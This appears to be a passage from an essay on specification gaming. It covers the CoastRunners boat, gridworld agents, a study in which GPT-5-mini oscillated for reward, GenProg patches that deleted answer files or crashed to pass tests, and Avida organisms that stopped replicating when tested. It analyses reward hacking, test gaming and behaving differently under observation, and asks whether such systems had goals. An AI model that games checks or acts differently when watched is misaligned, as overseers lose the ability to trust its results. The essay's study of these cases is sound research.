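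In CoastRunners, too, the boat earned points for each hit, and it apparently didn't lose enough by going back for another to cancel them. But making the points potential-based would not have fixed the problem by itself, because potential-based shaping only preserves the original reward's ranking of policies. If the targets were the only source of reward, the reward without them is zero everywhere, so all policies are equally good and remain so after shaping. OpenAI would first have had to reward finishing. People might have expected the points to act as a "shaping reward", but the term doesn't fit the reward as OpenAI describes it.

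### The same race on a grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the problem in a form that is easier to analyse. A boat moves one cell at a time round a small square track. It loses 1 point per move and earns 3 whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles clockwise. Every second cell of the track is an arrow, so sailing clockwise earns 3 − 2 = 1 point for every two moves. Stepping clockwise on to an arrow and then back earns the same. Either plan earns 50 points over an episode of 100 moves.

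The reward here gives no reason to prefer the loop, yet both algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained learned to move back and forth instead of completing the race. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a network trained only on the arrow rewards also found the exploit on its own. This is probably because moving between two cells is easier to discover by chance than going around the whole track.

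Leike and colleagues used two algorithms that choose moves differently. Rainbow picks the move for which it predicts the most reward. A2C uses predictions of reward only to train a separate actor, which need not estimate future reward when it chooses a move. Both received as input only a grid of numbers showing what was in each cell, without the score. Someone watching the boat move back and forth could not tell which policy was controlling it.

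Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the race to language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini settled into moving back and forth between two cells, and continued after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao class this as an exploit of the reward. But GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points of visible reward per episode, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed laps, averaged 24.1, close to the maximum of 25 for 50 moves. Some of the gap may come from GPT-5-mini's wandering before it settled into the loop. Still, looping earns no more points than sailing laps, so it is weak evidence that the model was trying to get points.

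### Means and side effects in the lagoon

Suppose first that the end was a high score, which is what training pushed towards. Hitting the targets was then a means by the counterfactual test, because the hits would have added nothing if the points had come anyway. Timing the turn was a means to hitting the targets, because it brought the boat to them as they reappeared. It would have been unnecessary if they had never disappeared. Burning was a side effect, because it earned nothing and a fireproof boat could have collected the same points on the same circle.

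Driving the wrong way is harder to classify. A boat can't circle without heading away from the finish some of the time, so at least some of the wrong-way driving was part of the means. Collisions were probably side effects, unless the boat was using other boats to help it turn.

Not finishing the race was also a side effect, unless crossing the line ends the game. Failing to finish earns no points in itself, so a boat that could finish and still collect everything from the lagoon would lose nothing by finishing. But if the game ends at the line, the boat has to avoid crossing it to keep scoring, and not finishing becomes a means. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to the score at the finish.

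These answers apply to the policy only if it sought points itself. It may instead have sought something more immediate, such as knocking targets over, without representing the score. In that case, hitting the targets was its end. Or it may have represented no outcome and simply turned whenever the shoreline looked a certain way, in which case nothing it did was a means or a side effect in the strict sense.

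| Outcome | Relative to the reward | Policy seeks points | Policy seeks hits | Policy represents no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting targets | Means | Means | End | Neither |
| Timing the turn | Means | Means | Means | Neither |
| Burning | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect | Neither |
| Not finishing | Side effect, or means if finishing ends the game | Same as for the reward | Same as for the reward | Neither |

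The recording fits all three policies. If OpenAI trained the network from scratch on this one game, a policy that seeks points seems the least likely, as with other classic game players. The recording barely helps to choose between the other two.

The AI Incident Database's only source for *Incident 65* is OpenAI's post about the boat. An automatic classifier has nevertheless filed the incident under AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. It also labels the outcome "Unintentional", which the database uses for unexpected results of pursuing a goal. Both labels presuppose a goal, but OpenAI's post contains no evidence that the policy had one.

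### Experiments that would decide the matter

The tests below all use a frozen policy. Researchers have run similar tests on other game-playing agents, though not often. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about such agents from papers that relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. They found that only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then ran their own tests on versions of Atari games that they could change directly.

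An experimenter could start by moving the three targets to another part of the lagoon. If the boat kept tracing its old circle, the loop would be a habit tied to the surroundings. If it changed course and hit the targets in their new places, the policy must have been using their position, but this could still be a reflex that turns the boat towards any target in view. To help rule out such a reflex, the experimenter could put a barrier in front of the targets, with a way round that first leads away from them. A simple reflex would run the boat into the barrier, while a policy that represented hitting the targets as an outcome might find the way round.

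The boat might also just steer badly once the targets move. Leike and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal across a bridge over lava, then shifted the bridge by one cell. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. As with the Lego arm, the experimenter needs a control, such as an equally noticeable change to the shoreline that leaves the targets where they were.

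In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular explanation holds that agents learn to aim at gaps they have made. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways and found that the network's sensitivity to the gap depended on where the gap was on the screen. This weakens the saliency maps, which show that sensitivity, as evidence of aiming. But the researchers didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so it may still have been aiming at the gap.

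A second experiment would stop the targets from reappearing. If the boat left the lagoon to find others, that would suggest that circling had been a means of hitting targets. If it stayed, it might be circling out of habit, or it might be waiting for targets that had always come back. A network without memory could not track how long it had waited. Delaying the targets' return by a few seconds would be more informative. If the boat slowed down or widened its circle to meet them, it would be adjusting its timing in order to hit them. If it kept the same pace and arrived too early every time, its timing would depend only on how long the circle takes, and would not serve the purpose of hitting targets.

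Awarding the points without a hit comes closest to the counterfactual test. The game would give the boat the loop's usual points wherever it went and no extra points for hits, so a boat that wanted points would have no reason to circle. Deducting a few points for circling would give it a reason to leave. If the boat then left the lagoon, and a control ruled out confusion, points were probably its end and the hits a means. If it stayed, it might have been seeking hits, following a habit or failing to notice that it no longer needed hits to get points. The last is quite likely, because the policy could detect the change only from the display.

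The fourth experiment would hide the score from the policy. On Universe, the experimenter would have to cover the digits only in the policy's copy of the picture, because the platform needs the original to measure how well the boat is doing. If the boat circled as before, the policy wasn't steering by the displayed number, but it could still be steering by an internal estimate of future points based on the targets it saw.

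The boat might play worse with its score hidden even if it had never been seeking a high score. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Their agent did worse when the score changed erratically, typically because it died early. One explanation they consider is that the agent had learned to associate a higher score with more reward. But Amidar is deterministic, so the agent may instead have used the score to tell how far into the game it was, and therefore which move came next.

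An experimenter could help separate these explanations by making the displayed score fall whenever the boat hit a target and rise whenever it kept away. If the boat began to avoid the targets, that would be good evidence that it sought a high score. If its timing merely became erratic, it had more likely used the score as a cue. If it carried on as before, either it didn't rely on the score or the policy couldn't work out that hits now lowered it. Ruling out the second possibility would require a policy trained under changing scoring rules.

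## Evolved creatures that exploited errors in simulated physics

Training in CoastRunners could change how the boat steered but not its hull, whereas artificial evolution can also change bodies. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of rigid blocks connected by joints. Each had a small network that turned signals from its limbs into forces on its joints. Many of them swam, crawled or hopped, but others scored well by falling over or by gaining energy from errors in the simulator. Some of these exploits depended more on a creature's shape than on its network, so it is hard to say what could have had a goal.

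### How evolutionary search works

Sims began with random genomes, each describing a body and its network. The computer built a creature from each genome, simulated it for about ten seconds and scored its fitness on a measure such as speed. In a typical population of 300, the best 60 survived and their offspring filled the other 240 places. The highest scorers had the most offspring. Some offspring were copies of one parent with random changes, and others combined parts of two. Sims ran this for 50 to 100 generations and then inspected the winners.

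Evolution changes genomes at random, so unlike gradient training, it can alter things that have no gradient, such as the number of limbs. The score also covers a creature's whole life, whereas many reinforcement learning algorithms credit particular actions with the rewards that followed. Because a genome stays the same while its creature lives, a high-scoring fall leads to more offspring that fall but doesn't make that creature more likely to fall again.

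*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of the best-known cases. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories through mailing lists, chose from 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors. They call it a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't show how often such exploits occur. The accounts are first-hand, but some describe work from more than 20 years earlier. They also note that surprise is subjective and that hindsight makes surprising results look more predictable than they were.

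The anecdotes are better evidence of how an exploit worked than of whether a creature had a goal. In most of the physics cases, the researchers identified an error, corrected it and stopped seeing the exploit, which suggests that they had found the cause. But the collection describes no experiments that changed a finished creature's environment to see how it would respond.

### Falling over instead of walking

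Sims wanted creatures that could move across land, so he scored them on their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over when the simulation started. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

Taller creatures scored higher because their centres moved farther when they fell. Suppose a rigid column is 10 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly. Its centre starts 5 metres above its foot, so if it pivots on its foot and lands flat, its centre ends up 5 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that averages 0.5 metres per second. A 20-metre column that falls the same way scores 1 metre per second. A mutation that adds height therefore raises the score immediately, while one that adds a leg may be useless until the network can move it in a suitable rhythm.

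Sims fixed this by switching off friction and muscle forces until each creature had collapsed and its centre of mass had settled at a stable low point. He started measuring only then, so falling no longer raised the creature's score.

Peter Krcah, who extended Sims's work using a different simulator, had a similar problem when he tried to breed creatures that jumped. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

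Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Scores improved nearly tenfold, and he was surprised to find that some of the highest scorers were extremely tall. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot into the air.

If the pole was a metre long, its foot could be almost a metre high when the head was about to hit the floor. Krcah's score still tracked the foot, because the foot had been the lowest block at the start. If the score had tracked whichever block was lowest at each moment, it would have switched to the head as it fell, and the creature would have gained little by turning over.

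### Energy from errors in the simulator

The towers and poles obeyed the simulated laws of physics, but Sims's swimmers exploited an error in the simulation. Sims first used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats velocity and force as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary movements, but errors built up during fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

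The error is easiest to see in a part that swings about a resting position like a weight on a spring. Let x be its distance from rest, v its velocity, h the length of a time step and ω a number that is larger for faster swings. The Euler method calculates

x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring. Suppose ω is 20 per second (a little over three swings per second) and each step lasts 0.01 seconds. If the part starts at rest at a distance of 1, the first two steps are as follows.

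| Step | Position | Velocity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 208 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −8 | 216.32 |

The energy should stay at 200. In the first step, the spring accelerates the part, but the method uses the old velocity of 0 to calculate the part's new position, so the part doesn't move. It therefore gains speed while the spring keeps all its stored energy.

Substituting the two update rules into the formula for energy gives

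E_new = (1 + h²ω²)E,

so the energy grows at every step. Frank Krauss and Daniel Maitre derive a similar result for a pendulum in Durham University's *Harmonic motion*, a lecture on simulation. They note that shorter steps make the gain smaller but never remove it. The same factor makes a simulated planet spiral away from its star, an example in astrobytes-edu's *The Failure of Naive Integration*.

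Because the gain depends on the square of ω, fast movements add far more energy than slow ones. At ω = 20, energy grows by 4 per cent per step, or about fiftyfold over one simulated second, compared with 0.04 per cent per step, or about 4 per cent per second, at ω = 2. A real creature would lose some of this energy to water resistance, but it could also turn some of it into forward motion by pushing against the water.

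Small parts are better suited to twitching than large ones. In Sims's published simulator, a joint's maximum strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it connected, while their mass depended on volume. Halving every dimension of a part therefore cuts its strength to a quarter and its mass to an eighth, so the joint can accelerate it twice as fast.

Sims's published simulator also replaced the Euler method with a more accurate one that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size. Krauss and Maitre describe a simpler remedy, calculating the new velocity first and using it to update the position. The errors in energy then cancel out over a full swing.

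Sims's jumpers used a different error. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Faulty physics remained a problem for people who later rebuilt his system with ready-made software. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, Taylor and Massey (2001) discuss the deficiencies of the physics engines they used.

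Nick Cheney and his co-workers found another such exploit in soft robots built from small cubes, or cells, of simulated muscle and supporting tissue. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated would be more stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. Repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

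The energy of the push can grow much faster than the time step. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink a millimetre into the floor in a step of 0.001 seconds, or a centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the floor pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can return a hundred times as much energy. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

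*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes the robots in detail but doesn't mention this exploit. The omission fits Lehman and colleagues' complaint that published papers usually report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones.

### Where the creatures could have had an end

Krcah's standing tower is the clearest case of an exploit without a goal. It earned its score by being tall and did nothing, so it can't have used a behaviour as a means. Its genome described a tall body, but nothing in that description had to represent a high score or any other outcome.

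The vibrating robots had very little with which to pursue a goal. In the design that Cheney and colleagues published, muscle cells expand and contract by 20 per cent at a preset frequency, and the robots have no sensors or controllers. Evolution uses a network to decide which material goes where, but the network's inputs are positions in the body, and it has no role once the body is built. If someone corrected the time step without breeding new robots, the old ones would have no way to detect the change, so they would pulse exactly as before and probably stop drifting.

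Sims's creatures had networks, but the sensors in his published system measured joint angles, contact with surfaces and, for some tasks, the direction of a light, not speed or fitness. The contact sensors didn't distinguish the ground from another part of the same body. A network could in principle combine these signals over time to estimate how far the creature had travelled, but a rigid column doesn't need this estimate to fall, because gravity will bring it down anyway.

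The twitching swimmers are a less clear case, because their networks did drive the movement. Some of the units Sims made available produce a regular wave even when their inputs are constant, so a twitch could have continued without outside information. Lehman and colleagues report no analysis of the cheating swimmers' networks. A fixed rhythm seems the most likely explanation, since it would have been enough to earn the score.

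The robots in the video game NERO raise a similar question. Players put walls around them so that they would evolve to walk round obstacles, but a bug in the physics engine let them evolve a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Evolution altered the networks that controlled the robots rather than their bodies. The wiggle may have been a means of reaching the other side, or the networks may have produced it as a reflex whenever a wall was near. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk round the walls, but that doesn't settle the question, because evolution could have replaced one reflex with another.

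Sims did evolve some creatures that responded to where something was. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* lists following among the tasks he selected them for. These creatures swam or crawled towards a light, and the successful ones changed course when he moved it. He could also reverse the signals from a follower's light sensors to make it flee.

This comes closer to a represented end, because changing an internal signal redirected the behaviour. But the signal indicated where the light was and need not have represented being near it as an outcome. A direct connection from a light sensor to a steering fin could make a creature follow the light or flee from it. The falling column and the twitching swimmer may not have had even a signal like this.

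### Purpose from selection

Some philosophers think a thing can have a purpose without representing a goal. A heart doesn't represent the circulation of blood, but most people would say it beats in order to circulate blood. Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) offered an explanation that applies to both organs and tools. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

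Wright's definition of function fits the columns. They evolved because tall bodies moved fast when they fell, and the speed resulted from their height. On this view, their height had the function of producing speed, although no part of the creatures represented speed.

The definition also fits some things that seem to have no function. Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine gas. The gas knocks him unconscious before he can repair the leak. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release results from the leak, so by Wright's definition the leak has the function of releasing gas, though hardly anyone would agree that it does.

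Ruth Millikan's account, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), excludes the leak because it requires a history of copying. Roughly, a trait has a "proper function" if its ancestors had an effect that helps explain why copies of the trait exist now. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks that survived by releasing gas. The height of a late-generation column has a proper function, because the column's ancestors left more offspring by falling fast. The first tall mutant had no such ancestors, so its height had no proper function, even if it fell just as well.

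Millikan's account also allows for failure. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but their tails still have the function of getting them there. Similarly, if Sims had propped up one of his evolved columns, its height would still have had the function of producing speed.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober adds a distinction that helps separate functions from by-products. He describes a toy containing balls of different sizes, the smallest of which are all green. The toy has several levels connected by holes that get smaller further down, so when a child shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small size, because their size let them through.

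In the same way, Sims's early runs selected for falling, because falling produced speed and faster creatures had more offspring. The creatures also looked ridiculous, but the scoring code didn't measure looks, so ridiculous-looking creatures were selected without being selected for looking ridiculous. The fix supports this description, because once falling no longer counted towards the score, Sims got creatures that moved in other ways, and some of those looked odd too.

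A body part can look useful even if selection never favoured having it. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin-like block on its back, which an observer might take for a stabiliser. It began as a large random block early in the creature's ancestry. Krcah's algorithm never removed body parts completely, so when the block got in the way of swimming, mutations could only shrink it and move it somewhere less obstructive. Its small size reduced the interference, but the creature had no use for the block itself.

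In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers used Aevol, a program that simulates the evolution of genomes, to evolve organisms that secreted a molecule that helped their neighbours. They then increased the fitness penalty for secretion. Most populations quickly lost the trait, but some kept it every time the researchers repeated this second stage. In those populations, the genes for secretion often shared a stretch of DNA with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism too. Selection for metabolism had preserved secretion, so secretion resembles a side effect, even though the organisms need not have had goals.

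### Whether a selected function is a means

Falling looks like a means, since the columns fell because falling had led to speed. It also passes the counterfactual test on the retrained reading, if further evolution replaces retraining. If Sims had given every creature the same high speed score whatever it did, falling would have lost its advantage. Millikan would also resist the idea that "means" is only a metaphor here, because on her view human purposes are proper functions too. A desire, for example, has the function of helping to bring about what is desired.

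A person takes a ladder to a shelf because she expects it to help her reach the shelf, whereas a column falls because of gravity and its shape, which came from selection among its ancestors. The column would still fall if it could get speed some other way during its own life, so its fall fails the test on the frozen reading.

Critics object that selected functions depend on a creature's history, which can make no difference to what it does now. Suppose the random genomes at the start of a run happened to include a column identical, block for block, to one that evolved later. Both would fall the same way and earn the same score, but only the later column's height would have the function of producing speed. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" (1987), a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that lightning creates by accident, raises the same problem for theories that make the contents of a mind depend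 on its past.

Millikan's defenders reply that many useful categories depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. A heart that can't pump still counts as a defective heart, which would be hard to explain if functions depended only on present abilities. This is a good defence of using selected functions to explain why something exists. But whether a creature uses falling as a means depends on what produces its behaviour now, so the answer must be the same for both of the identical columns.

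A practical objection is also that selected functions predict little about new situations. Knowing that twitching evolved for speed doesn't tell an engineer what a swimmer will do once the simulator conserves energy. A swimmer that represented the goal of getting far from its starting point might try paddling, while one with a fixed rhythm would keep twitching without getting anywhere. Both could have evolved to twitch for the same reason and scored equally well before the correction.

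The best reply is that selected functions predict what will happen over generations. As long as the error remains, mutations that weaken the twitch should tend to disappear. Once someone corrects the error, twitching should fade or give way to something else, as it did in Sims's work. Selection can also produce creatures that adjust during their own lives, such as those that followed a light. But to predict how one of these creatures will respond, an investigator would have to examine or test the mechanism that lets it adjust. So a selected function resembles a means, but it explains the population rather than the choices of any one creature. Dennett's standard would not support attributing a goal to the columns either, since physics predicts their fall as well as it predicts the rock that blocks a pipe.

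It is less clear whether the idea applies to gradient-based reinforcement learning, because Millikan's account depends on copying, whereas gradient training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly. Justin Garson has argued for a broader account that includes things that persist because of their effects without being copied, such as brain connections that survive while others die off. This account extends naturally to behaviour that training strengthens because it earned reward. In this broader sense, the one-weight arm's flip had the function of earning reward, although its single weight represented no such goal.

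Even when a policy represents an end, that end may differ from the function for which training selected the behaviour. Turner's agent, for example, is rewarded for reaching the only red object around. In Sober's terms, there is "selection for" reaching the object, but only "selection of" agents that reach red things. The trained network might nevertheless represent redness and steer towards it. In that case, if someone paints the object blue and puts a red ball in the opposite corner, the agent will go to the ball.

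## Evolved programs that deleted answers, crashed opponents or played dead

Some evolved programs have done things that would get a person accused of sabotage or fraud. One deleted the files that held the correct answers to its tests. Another won games by crashing its opponents' software, and some simulated organisms stopped reproducing whenever a researcher tested how fast they reproduced. Random changes and selection produced all three behaviours.

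### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolution. The user supplies the program and a set of tests. The program passes some of these tests and fails at least one because of the bug. GenProg makes altered copies of the program, runs each copy on the tests and breeds from those that pass the most.

*Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) describes a version that edits a program's processor instructions. It keeps 40 candidates at a time and chooses each parent by taking the highest scorer of three. It then deletes an instruction, copies one to another place or swaps two, mostly among the instructions that the program runs when it fails. A tenth of the new candidates combine parts of two parents instead. The search ends when a candidate passes every test, or after ten generations. It never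 writes a new instruction, but some successful repairs needed only one swap.

A candidate's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes, with more weight on those that show the bug. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives an example of what this count can miss. The small web server nullhttpd had a security hole in its code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The researchers had five tests of ordinary functions, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST support.

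Suppose each ordinary test counts for 1 and the test for the bug counts for 10. The faulty server scores 5. A proper repair scores 15, but so does a server without POST, because none of the five ordinary tests uses it. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair. If the new test used POST, a proper repair would have scored 16 and the server without POST still 15. Smith, Barr and colleagues argue more generally that the tests used to create patches can't distinguish correct patches from those that break something untested.

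### Passing tests by doing nothing

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time. A list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is in order if

aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs that could be in the wrong order, so deleting the instruction that prints the result might be enough to pass a test of whether the list is sorted. The patch would have failed a second test that checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input.

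In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, so that a program caught in an endless loop wouldn't hold up the search. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and never reached the limit, because a sleeping program does no computing. Weimer writes that these programs slept "to avoid" the check, but a program can sleep without any information about the limit.

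GenProg also produced a patch that made the PHP interpreter crash every time. When a program ends on a Unix system, the system reports a number that combines the program's exit code with a code for any crash. PHP's test software and GenProg's decoded this number differently, so a crash counted as a pass. This could happen, for example, if one of them read only the exit code part, because that part is 0 after a crash and 0 normally means success.

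The patched sorting program prints nothing, whether or not it is being tested. It has no internal state that represents passing a test, so its empty output is neither a means nor a side effect in the strict sense. The patch may still have a selected function. GenProg kept it because it passed the tests, which is enough for Wright's definition of function. But if a single edit produced the patch and the search then ended, the patch lacked the successful ancestors that Millikan's definition requires.

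### Whether deleting the answers had a function

In the best-known GenProg exploit, researchers rewarded candidate programs for output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give perfect scores to it and all its peers.

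Weimer describes the patch as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing". Lehman and colleagues leave out the second half, which helps explain the score, because with no file and no output the comparison found no difference. Neither account explains how rearranging a program's instructions led it to delete a file. Lehman and colleagues cite a paper by Schulte and colleagues that doesn't mention the deletion. Schulte and colleagues do warn that mutated programs can execute arbitrary code, so they ran them inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one.

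The peers' perfect scores matter because selection acts on differences in score. Returning an empty list raised only that program's score, whereas deleting the files raised every score. If 40 candidates are tied, each is equally likely to become a parent, so a single deleter among them can expect to keep its 1-in-40 share in the next generation. Unlike secretion in the Aevol experiments, deleting files did not reduce a candidate's own fitness, so selection would neither remove nor spread the behavior.

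The order of testing complicates this slightly. Suppose the deleter is the tenth of 40 candidates to run. The first nine keep their ordinary scores, and the other 31 get perfect ones. In tournaments of three, the deleter's chance of becoming a parent rises from 2.5 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. The 30 candidates that run after it have the same chance, although they delete nothing. In Sober's terms, there is selection for being scored after the files are gone, and the deleter is one of many candidates that benefit.

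If candidates that printed something still lost marks after the deletion, selection would have favoured printing nothing. A silent candidate that left the files alone would have scored as well as a silent one that deleted them. Deleting the files would have given a candidate an advantage only if the researchers had restored them before each test, but then its peers would not have had perfect scores.

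Selection could also have acted between searches. Schulte and colleagues ran many searches in parallel and stopped at the first success, so a search containing a deleter would probably finish early and provide the result the researchers received. The deletion might therefore help a whole search succeed without helping the deleter within it. Even then, the result could be any of the perfect scorers, and later searches wouldn't inherit the deletion. On the account that Lehman and colleagues give, then, the deletion probably had no selected function, at least in Millikan's sense. It produced perfect scores by accident, though it looks more like deliberate cheating than any of GenProg's other exploits.

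### The move, the crash and the forfeit

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen ended a graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin with a tic-tac-toe tournament in which players had to get five in a row on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move.

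The network's output units were exponential, so it could choose squares very far away. If a unit turns a signal x into the coordinate eˣ, a signal of 3 gives a square about 20 places away, and a signal of 14 gives one about 1.2 million places away. When a network opened with an extremely distant move, the opposing program enlarged its stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Evolution favoured networks that made such moves because they won many matches. Lehman and colleagues don't report how far away the moves were. But if an opponent used one byte for every square of a grid 1.2 million squares on each side, it would need about 1.4 trillion bytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997.

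Suppose a person had done this on purpose. His end would be to win, and he wins if his opponent forfeits. The crash would be a means, because he would have had no reason to cause it if the organisers had restarted crashed programs without a penalty. The distant move would be a means to the crash. Against an opponent that didn't crash, it would waste a turn, since a piece a million squares away can't help make five in a row. If the crash also stopped the other student from showing how well her program played, that would be a side effect.

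The same order holds relative to the score. Selection kept the distant move because it crashed opponents, which led to forfeits that raised the score. Unlike the deletion, the move helped only the network that made it, so it had a selected function if it spread through copying. Lehman and colleagues, however, call the ability to make such moves a by-product of the encoding, which was meant to allow a broad range of coordinates.

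The network output a move, and the crash and forfeit happened in other people's software. Its input was the board, so it had no direct information about how an opponent stored the game or how much memory was left, and it received no new position after a crash. If it moved first, the board was empty whoever the opponent was. Unless the network also had a memory or some randomness, it would then have made the same opening move against every opponent, including one that stored only a list of occupied squares and so would not crash.

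The move was therefore most likely neither a means nor a side effect for the network. An experimenter could check by playing the frozen network against opponents that can handle distant moves. If the network kept opening a million squares away and losing, the move would be a fixed habit.

### Organisms that stopped during a test

Charles Ofria's organisms are a harder case, because their behaviour depended on the input they received. They were short strings of commands that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a program called Avida. Avida gives the organisms numbers to process and runs them faster if they perform certain tasks, such as adding two of the numbers, so they also replicate faster.

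Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates, where slow replicators can beat faster ones if mutations harm them less, a result that Caltech reported as "survival of the flattest". To study this robustness separately, Ofria tried to stop the organisms from getting faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

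Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that he had been using the same input numbers in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the test never detected their greater speed. In an earlier account in Discover (2005), they stopped processing numbers instead. Either response would have let them survive the test, because the system eliminated only mutants that were faster than their parents. Ofria used the words "Let's play dead" when he described this to the magazine, as though the organisms had decided to do it.

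Playing dead is closer to a means than deleting the answers. It helped the organisms that did it and not their rivals, so selection could favour it over many generations. This gave it a selected function, getting the organism through the test. It was also selective, because the same organism, with the same commands, replicated on some inputs and stopped on others, where stopping was useful.

A stored cue is enough to make an organism play dead. It could compare its input with a certain number and skip the copying commands if the two matched. This procedure doesn't have to represent testing, elimination or survival. Selection had already linked the number to the right response, as the knee reflex links a tap to a kick.

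The counterfactual test for a frozen policy would help show whether the organisms halted in order to survive. Suppose Ofria had kept running the test with the old numbers but stopped eliminating fast mutants. An organism that halted in order to survive would have had no reason to halt, while one that only matched numbers would have halted anyway. The number-matching organism would also have halted if the same numbers had turned up in the ordinary environment, where stopping only wasted time. These results would not be conclusive, since an organism that did represent survival might not have been able to detect that the danger had gone. Neither account reports such an experiment, but number matching alone explains everything they describe.

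Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary one, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test, and if it survived, it could replicate faster afterwards.

A simple model shows why this paid. Suppose an ordinary population doubles in every period, while organisms that perform a task half the time grow at one and a half times that rate. Half of these mutants die in the test, so a group that starts at the same size as an ordinary one falls to a half. After t periods, the two groups have grown to

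ordinary: 2ᵗ

mutants: ½ × 2^(1.5t).

They are equal after two periods, and after ten the mutants are ahead by a factor of 16. The mutants pay for the test once, and their faster growth keeps compounding. (The model ignores further mutations, each of which would bring another test.)

Performing the task at random required less discrimination from the organisms than stopping at a familiar signal. They could no longer tell the test from the ordinary environment and behaved the same way in both. The randomness could come from the inputs themselves, if an organism performed the task on some numbers and not on others. The second response is therefore further from a means than the first, although in a person, performing a forbidden task at random to reduce the chance of getting caught would look more cunning. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent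 and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

### Inferring intent from how an act looks

When a student deletes an answer key, his teacher can reasonably infer that he meant to affect his mark, because he had to find the file and work out what it was for, and students rarely delete such files by accident. Neither reason applies to GenProg. A search with 40 candidates and ten generations tries up to 400 programs, and Schulte and colleagues ran 100 searches for each faulty program, for a total of up to 40,000 candidates. If one random edit in 10,000 produced a program that deletes a file, 40,000 candidates would include about four such programs on average.

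Researchers are also more likely to notice the accidents that raise a score. Weimer lists others that can't have raised it. Some candidates killed the command shell that had started them. Some used so much memory that Linux began shutting down programs to free it, and sometimes shut down GenProg. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers the team was using, suspected the team of spamming. The full list is consistent with random edits to programs that had too much access to their surroundings, though an observer who saw only the deleted answers might suspect a plan to raise the score.

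A program's behavior can mislead us about its knowledge as well as its intent. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which evolved networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks appeared to learn this very well, although they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the networks did the opposite of whatever had last earned them a reward. Presenting the objects in random order removed this shortcut.

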